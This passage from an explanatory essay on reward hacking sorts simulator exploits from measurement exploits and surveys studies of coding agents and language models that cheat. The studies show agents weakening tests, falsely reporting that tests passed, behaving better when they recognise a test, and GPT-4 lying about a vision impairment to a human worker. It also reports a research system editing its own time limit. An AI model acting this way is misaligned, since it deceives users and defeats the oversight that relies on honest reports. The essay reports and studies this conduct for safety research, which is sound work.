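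Instructions also change how often agents cheat. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, told agents that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, and 33% of them cheated in the first round. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, told agents not to cheat on a set of cybersecurity tasks. The strictest warning reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, though four models cheated more with a warning than without one.

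Kouremetis's study also weakens the objection, because the cheating did not depend on planted flaws. Agents looked up published solutions on the internet or searched the surrounding system for the answer. When given no warning, the 22 models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating. The pass rate overstated their ability by 15.4 points, and 37.1% of all passes involved cheating. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five leading models the UK's AI Security Institute tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated, and that most would not admit it when asked.

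Earlier audits had found much less cheating. According to Kouremetis, the US standards agency NIST found it in only 0.3% of its logs from Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark. That is a share of all logs, so it isn't directly comparable with the 37.1%, which is a share of passes. NIST also used logs that researchers had already collected for other purposes, and warns that it may have missed some cases.

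Staged tests can also make a model look more honest than it is. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Anthropic models a task designed to tempt them to cheat. Adding one line identifying the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but barely changed the older Fable 5.1's, which went from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task that happened to have flaws. These results are tentative and come from a couple of days' work. But if a model behaves better when it can tell it is being tested, its test results will be misleading in much the same way as those of Ofria's organisms.

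Ofria had to measure the organisms in the environment where they lived, and researchers have begun to measure coding agents during real work. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examines 8,600 work sessions from a public collection called SWE-chat and from the researchers' own use. A language model graded each session against a detailed set of rules, and a second model challenged every severe finding. In the SWE-chat sessions, agents seriously misrepresented their success 1.8% of the time, for example by reporting that tests had passed when they had not run them. In 1.9% of sessions, they seriously weakened the checks on their work without permission, and some of these agents disabled tests after reasoning that they shouldn't.

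These rates are far below the worst results in staged tests, but they count only severe cases and cover a different range of behaviour. They also include only what the judging model could detect in the session record.

User complaints can't show how often agents tamper with tests. The website Reward Hacking in the Wild has collected 3,607 public reports of AI agents misbehaving, and its software labels 217 as reward hacking and 45 as tampering with tests. Nobody has verified the reports or counted the sessions in which nothing went wrong. Users also won't report a disabled test if they never notice it.

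## Sorting the cases and what they imply for real-world agents

Three questions help show whether an exploit matters outside the setting where it appeared: Would correct physics end it? Would a better measure of success end it? Would a system in real use have the same flaw? The table gives the answers for the cases so far.

| Case | What the agent exploited | Would correct physics end it? | Would a better measure end it? | Would a deployed system share the flaw? |
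|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sims's swimmers and jumpers | Errors in calculating motion and collisions | Yes | No | No |
| Cheney's soft robots | Time steps too long to catch contact with the ground | Yes | No | No |
| Feldt's aircraft brakes | A force too large for the computer to store | Yes | No | Only if a real gauge also rolls over |
| Sliding robots in Habitat | Obstacles that did not stop a robot | Yes | Only partly | No |
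| Box surfing | Agents that push themselves along without a floor | Yes | No | A robot would not, a video game would |
| Five-in-a-row program | Opponents that ran out of memory | No | Only if a crash stopped counting as a win | Yes, against the same opponents |
| StarCraft agents that fled | A boundary that handed control to the game's own AI | No | Yes | If it has a similar hand-over |
| Koos's walking robot | Simulated contact between feet and floor | Yes | No | No |
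| Doom agent | Fireballs that the learned model got wrong | Yes | No | No |
| CoastRunners boat, StarCraft shields | Points for things that come back | No | Yes | If its targets also come back |
| Flipped Lego brick | The height of the brick's bottom face | No | Yes | If it tracks the same face |
| Falling towers, somersaulting poles | Speed or height gained by toppling | No | Yes | Yes, with the same rule |
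| Hand in front of the camera | A single view with little depth | No | Yes | If it relies on one camera |
| Wrong drawer | A reward model that hardly told drawers apart | No | Yes | Yes, as a real arm showed |
| Evolved radio | Very short readings, and radio signals in the room | No, the physics was real | Yes | Only near similar signals |
| GenProg's patches | Tests that checked too little or lay unprotected | No | Yes | If its tests are similar |
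| Ofria's organisms | A test that differed from normal life | No | Yes | If agents can recognise the test |
| Coding agents that cheat | Visible tests, readable answers, weak checks | No | Yes | Often |

Most rows fit the expected pattern. A real machine usually lacks the flaw when correct physics would end the exploit, but may well have a similar one when only a better measure of success would. Researchers compared training with the intended setting in four rows (the sliding robots, the walking robot, the Doom agent and the wrong drawer), and all four results fit the pattern. For most other simulated cases, the last column is based on physics or on a guess about how engineers would measure success.

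The five-in-a-row program and the radio are exceptions. The program's dynamics exploit worked on its real opponents, and the radio's measurement exploit might fail in another room. The kind of exploit is a good first guide to whether it will transfer, but someone still has to check whether the deployed system has the flaw.

### Two published ways of sorting

Lehman and colleagues divide their anecdotes into four groups, two of which concern exploits. "Misspecified fitness functions" covers cases where the experimenter asked for something other than what they wanted, such as the falling towers, GenProg's patches and Ofria's organisms. "Unintended debugging" covers cases where evolution found a bug, such as the swimmers, the aircraft brakes and the five-in-a-row program. These two groups largely match the split between measurement and dynamics exploits.

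The carbon atoms that William Punch's search piled onto a single point can be classified in two ways. Lehman and colleagues treat the case as a misspecified fitness function. It can also be read as an exploit of simulated physics, because the pile did have very low energy under the physicists' model of the forces, so the score was correct for the simulation and the simulated physics was wrong. Both readings are reasonable because the same formula served as the physics and the score, and correcting it would have fixed both.

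Knowing that a case involved a bug isn't enough to tell whether the exploit transfers. An evolved agent playing the Atari game Q\*bert found a way to finish the first level without moving on to the next. The platforms blinked and the agent kept gaining points, scoring almost a million when the previous best was around 24,000. This bug is in the game itself, so the trick would work for anyone playing that version. In another case, a change to a simulator had accidentally disabled a robot arm's main motor. The search revealed this bug without exploiting it, by finding a way for the arm to reach its targets without the motor. The arm turned its elbow slowly away and whipped it back, which swung the whole robot round.

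Dharna and colleagues sort their cases by whether the reward or the environment is flawed, but explain that the boundary is fuzzy because the reward and the environment together specify the task. Their environment group includes box surfing, the Doom agent and a safety test of OpenAI's GPT-4. In that test, the model had to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots, and it persuaded a human worker to solve it by claiming to have a vision impairment. The researchers running the test had suggested hiring someone and passed on the messages, but the lie came from the model. The environment group therefore includes both errors in simulated contact and the trust of a real person, and only that trust would still be there after deployment.

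Dharna and colleagues leave two further cases out of both groups and discuss them in a later chapter on foundation models (large models trained on very broad data). Both cases combine a peculiarity of the environment with a flaw in the measure of success, so they are a useful test of the distinction.

### An agent that hallucinated its goal

In one benchmark task in the dungeon game NetHack, an agent must find the Oracle, a character who lives somewhere between the fourth and ninth levels. The agent receives a reward only when it reaches the Oracle, which almost never happens by chance.

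*Motif* (2023) describes an attempt to help the agent with a language model, Llama 2. The model compared pairs of short messages that NetHack shows the player, such as "The door opens.", and chose the one that suggested more progress. The researchers trained a reward model on these choices and added its output to the reward for finding the Oracle. The agent then succeeded in about 30% of its games according to *Motif*, or 40% according to Dharna and colleagues. Earlier methods that didn't use human demonstrations had made no meaningful progress.

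The researchers watched the games and saw that the agent almost never left the first level. It stayed alive for thousands of turns until it met a yellow mold, a monster whose body contains a hallucinogen, which it killed and ate. While a NetHack character hallucinates, the game draws every monster as another creature, chosen at random each turn. The agent then stayed close to a monster without attacking it. If the game drew that monster as the Oracle, the benchmark recorded a success, because it checked only what the neighbouring character looked like.

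This worked so often because each turn gave the monster another chance to look like the Oracle. In an example with invented numbers, a game that chose among 400 appearances each turn would give a single monster about a 39% chance of looking like the Oracle at least once in 200 turns. The agent therefore had to keep the monster alive and survive its attacks for as long as possible.

This was a measurement exploit, because the real Oracle was still several levels below. NetHack's designers intended hallucination to work this way, so there was no faulty physics to correct. The sensing failed because the benchmark checked the picture instead of the game's record of which creature was there. The agent also changed that picture by eating the mold, so it tampered with the input to the reward.

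The exact trick needs a rule that only a game like NetHack has, where eating something can make the target seem to appear. A warehouse robot can't do that. But if the robot's own image classifier decides whether it has found the right parcel, and glare from a window sometimes causes false detections, the robot could learn to wait by the window.

The researchers fixed the measure by counting a success only if the agent stood next to the Oracle and was not hallucinating. An agent trained with this rule still solved the task, though less often, so the method could produce some real skill, which the exploit had hidden.

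*Motif* also found that the flaw did not always lead to the exploit. When the instructions to Llama 2 were reworded without changing the meaning much, the resulting agent went down through the dungeon to look for the real Oracle, even though the benchmark would still have accepted a hallucinated one. Agents trained only on the reward for finding the Oracle did not discover the exploit either. *Motif* calls the problem "misalignment by composition", because neither reward produced the behaviour on its own. The language model's preferences taught the agent to survive and fight, and the reward for finding the Oracle then led it to use those skills on yellow molds.

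### Items that nobody had crafted

In the game Minecraft, players gather materials and use them to make increasingly better tools. Dharna and colleagues describe an OpenAI agent that played it with a keyboard and mouse, like a person. The agent first learned from online videos to imitate human players. OpenAI then trained it further with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for obtaining useful items.

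If a player clicks on an item in Minecraft's recipe book and closes the inventory at the right moment, the item appears in the inventory although the player hasn't made it. The player can't use the item and Minecraft doesn't count it as crafted, but OpenAI's reward function counted it as obtained. The agent learned to collect the reward for a crafting table this way. Without a real table, it couldn't make even a wooden pickaxe, so it missed the rewards for everything that requires one.

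The exploit needed both a game that displays items that don't exist and a reward based on the display, so correcting either would have ended it. It counts as a measurement exploit because the intended outcome, a usable table, was missing even in the game. But if OpenAI had moved the agent to a version of Minecraft without the display error and kept the same reward, the exploit would have earned no reward, and the loss would have counted toward the dynamics term.

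Real record-keeping can have both flaws. Suppose a factory's stock database lists a part as soon as someone opens an order for it, and a robot earns a point for every part the database lists. The robot could earn points just by opening orders, and training it with more accurate simulated physics would not prevent this.

A second Minecraft agent scored better without the trick. It had extra practice at imitating the first few minutes of human games, and it made real crafting tables and went on to earn later rewards. The first agent's trick earned an easy reward but cut it off from larger ones, like the robot arm that held a Lego brick and never stacked it. The researchers suggest that the second agent avoided this because it already knew the basic steps well enough.

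### What an agent can take with it

An agent might keep the skill of finding exploits, or the tendency to use them, even if a particular exploit stops working. For example, a hide-and-seek agent can't surf on a real box, but learning to surf in simulation might have made it better at finding weaknesses or more likely to exploit them.

Only the exploit itself could carry over from Sims's swimmers. Evolution did all the searching, and a finished swimmer only repeats its twitching, whatever water it is in. The same is true of Koos's gaits, which consist of two numbers. Any skill at finding flaws belongs to the search procedure, which starts from scratch on each new task. A language model keeps what it learned from one task to the next and can look for weaknesses while it works, so skill and tendency are mainly a concern with models of this kind.

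*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) provides evidence about the skill. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train language models to find loopholes in sets of rules, and closed each loophole after a model had used it. Models trained on real historical regulations found more loopholes in fictional and synthetic rule sets than models trained directly on those sets. The directly trained models found about 52% of the loopholes in each, and the best version trained on historical regulations found over 15 percentage points more. That margin is probably slightly inflated, because that version was picked as the best of several saved during training.

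This result complicates the usual repair of correcting the measure after seeing it exploited, as Krcah did with his creatures' scoring rule and many engineers do with rewards. Each correction removes one exploit, but if the learner is a language model that keeps its skills, a long series of corrections may also train it to find the next exploit.

### Hacks learned in one task and used in another

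Other experiments, including two from 2025 that Wang and colleagues review, test the tendency to cheat. In *School of Reward Hacks*, Taylor, Chua and colleagues trained language models on examples of cheating at harmless tasks, and the models then showed misaligned behaviour elsewhere, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what their developers want. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic found that misaligned behaviour spread similarly after a model learned to cheat in the kind of training the company uses for its products. According to Wang and colleagues, these wider effects can include hiding intentions and pretending to share the developers' aims, and they can persist after later safety training.

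A model may also learn a different way of cheating from the one it practised. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), models could cheat by overriding the program that checked their answers. The researchers then tested the trained models on HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, and some wrote code that produced the right output only for the visible tests. Between 5% and 40% of the solutions that passed those tests looked like exploits of this kind. For one model, Qwen3-8B, the rate was 3% after learning from examples and 17% after reinforcement learning. The researchers conclude that models carry over a "disposition" to exploit rather than any one technique.

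Reward hacking can spread between quite different tasks. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) reports that training a model to cheat on code raised its rate of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) from 36.2% to 58.7%. Training for sycophancy instead raised the rate of cheating on code from 4.2% to 28.3%.

*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) found that the wider misbehaviour rose clearly once models began to cheat in training, but not in models that never learned to cheat. Models trained with instructions that described cheating as compatible with good behaviour showed about as little wider misbehaviour as those that never learned to cheat. This protection was hard to achieve by other means. A model trained on documents that taught the same belief stated it even under hostile questioning, but learning to cheat still made the model misbehave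 more widely.

The behavior that spreads therefore depends on both the cheating itself and how the training presents it. This might matter for simulator exploits, because researchers who test an algorithm on Atari games often regard a loophole as fair play. A model trained under that description might learn to win at Atari without learning any worse behavior.

These experiments can't settle whether exploiting a physics bug teaches a model to cheat elsewhere, because all the cheating in them exploits measurement, through tests, judges or scoring rules. A direct comparison would be to train one copy of a model in a simulator with a physics bug and another in a corrected simulator, then give both a programming task with a weak test. If the first copy cheated more on the programming task, exploiting the bug would have taught it something that carries over to tasks without the bug.

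### Planted bugs and readable answers in the same games

The closest available comparison measures how often models use each kind of flaw, not what they learn from it. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, gave 12 language models text versions of familiar games and a small file system to browse. In 13 games, a file contained the solution. Five of these games also had a version with a planted bug that the model could find by reading the source code. Software recorded each time a model opened the solution or used the bug.

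Most of the bugs are flaws in how the game responds to a move. In Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks between pegs and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one, but the faulty version allows this. In a sliding-tile puzzle, the faulty version lets the player swap any two neighbouring tiles. Using these bugs is a dynamics exploit, because the disks and tiles end up in the right places. The Sudoku bug is a measurement flaw, because the check for a win ignores squares that the player has filled with zeros.

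Reading the solution is a measurement exploit if the score is meant to measure whether the model can solve the puzzle, because the model gives the correct answer without working it out.

On average, the models used a planted bug in 34.8% of runs and read the solution in 12.7%. Eleven of the 12 models used a bug more often than they read the solution. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, for example, used a bug in 28% of runs and never read a solution. The exception was Grok 4.1 Fast, which read the solution in 56.3% of runs and used a bug in 32%.

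It would be easy to conclude that models are more willing to exploit a faulty game than to look up the answer, but the comparison isn't clean. The two averages cover different numbers of games, and some bugs are easier to find than others. Roth and colleagues also point out that a weak model might trigger a bug by accident. A model that puts a large disk on a small one may have lost track of the rules, whereas it has to go looking for a solution file. (It may still open the file out of curiosity.)

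If one tendency explains both kinds of exploit, the models that read more solutions should also use more bugs. In the same figures, the correlation between the two rates across the 12 models is about 0.01, or practically zero. Each model played the games with bugs only 25 times, so a weak link could go unnoticed, but there is no sign of a strong one. Roth and colleagues likewise conclude that a model's behaviour in one setting doesn't predict its behaviour in another.

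This is compatible with the experiments in which cheating spread, because those compared a model before and after training, while Roth and colleagues compared models from different developers. Learning to cheat in one way may make a model cheat more in every way, and developers may separately train their models not to open answer files. GPT-5.4's rates of 0% and 28% would fit that explanation, though Roth and colleagues did not test it.

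Two of their other findings help predict how an agent will behave at work. Most models cheated more as the games became harder, so a low rate of cheating on easy tasks doesn't mean the rate will be low on hard ones. In ten consecutive games of Wordle with a readable answer, the models that cheated often didn't start until several games in, but then almost always cheated again, so a short test could miss them.

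### What simulator exploits are evidence of

One way to use these cases is to keep the measurement exploits as evidence about real-world agents and discount the simulator exploits. Lehman and colleagues come close to this. They connect misspecified fitness functions to AI safety researchers' concern that rewards that look sensible can lead to perverse results. They draw a practical lesson from simulator bugs, which is that researchers should regularly watch what their simulated solutions do.

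Exploits of simulated physics should count for less as evidence about real-world agents, both because most of them don't transfer and because engineers can improve a simulator by comparing it with the real machine. Such comparisons have greatly narrowed the gap between simulation and reality for walking robots, so a count of simulator exploits from the 1990s would badly overstate the trouble a modern walking robot has on a real floor.

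The other view counts both kinds of exploit as evidence about optimizers. Dharna and colleagues argue that optimization "does not respect the nominal boundaries of a task", and support this with similar exploits found by unrelated methods. An evolutionary algorithm had to find a gait for a six-legged robot in which no foot touched the ground, and it turned the robot over to walk on its elbows. Years later, a reinforcement learning method had a simulated humanoid slide along on its hips with its feet in the air. DeepMind's reply about designers' false assumptions is consistent with this view.

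For evolution, and for agents that learn a task from scratch, the second view is persuasive. Such an optimizer has no information about whether a gain came from the physics or the measurement. Sims's work shows this, because the same method produced swimmers that exploited the simulator's arithmetic and towers that exploited the scoring rule, depending on which flaw was easier to reach.

This shows that a search will use a flaw it can reach, but it doesn't show how many such flaws real systems contain. We also need separate evidence about language models, because they can read the rules and may treat a bug differently from an answer file, as GPT-5.4 appears to have done.

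It is right to discount a particular exploit if it relies on a flaw the deployed system lacks, but not just because it looks like a bug. An exploit that won't work in the deployed system can still provide evidence about the search that found it.

### Flaws that only a laboratory would have

Many measurement exploits might also be less relevant to real-world agents. Adding a few white lines stopped the simulated hand's trick, and one extra condition stopped NetHack's hallucinated Oracle from counting. A careful company might have no such flaws in how it measures success, just as the physical world has no rounding errors to exploit.

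Some recent experiments are artificial on purpose. To study cheating as it developed, *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) let models rewrite the program that scored them. The paper states that this is not meant to represent how companies usually set up coding systems, and that restricting a model's access to the tests is generally simpler than the paper's own remedy.

The objection is correct about those flaws, and anyone who discounts Sims's swimmers should discount them too. It is weaker for systems meant to be used in the laboratory. Dharna and colleagues report that FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model writes programs to solve mathematical problems, produced a program that found the correct answer in the computer's memory and replaced it with one that was easier to match. The AI Scientist, a system that runs machine-learning experiments by itself, sometimes hit a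 two-hour time limit. In one run it edited its own code to allow four hours instead of making the experiment faster. Nobody had planted these weaknesses as a test, and the researchers were using both systems for their intended purpose.

Flaws in the measure of success are also harder to notice than flaws in simulated physics, because the score can stay high on the real machine. Even if laboratories produce both kinds equally often, more of the measurement flaws will probably reach deployment.

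Dharna and colleagues describe how researchers at DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center used reinforcement learning to control a tokamak, a reactor that holds extremely hot gas, or plasma, in place with magnetic coils. The controller kept the plasma stable, which the physicists had doubted was possible, but it did so with coils intended for another purpose. This put so much mechanical strain on the reactor that the physicists asked the team never to use the strategy again. The controller had stabilized real plasma in a real reactor, but its reward left out the strain, which a human engineer would have known to avoid. The team then retrained the controller without access to those coils, and it still learned to control the plasma.
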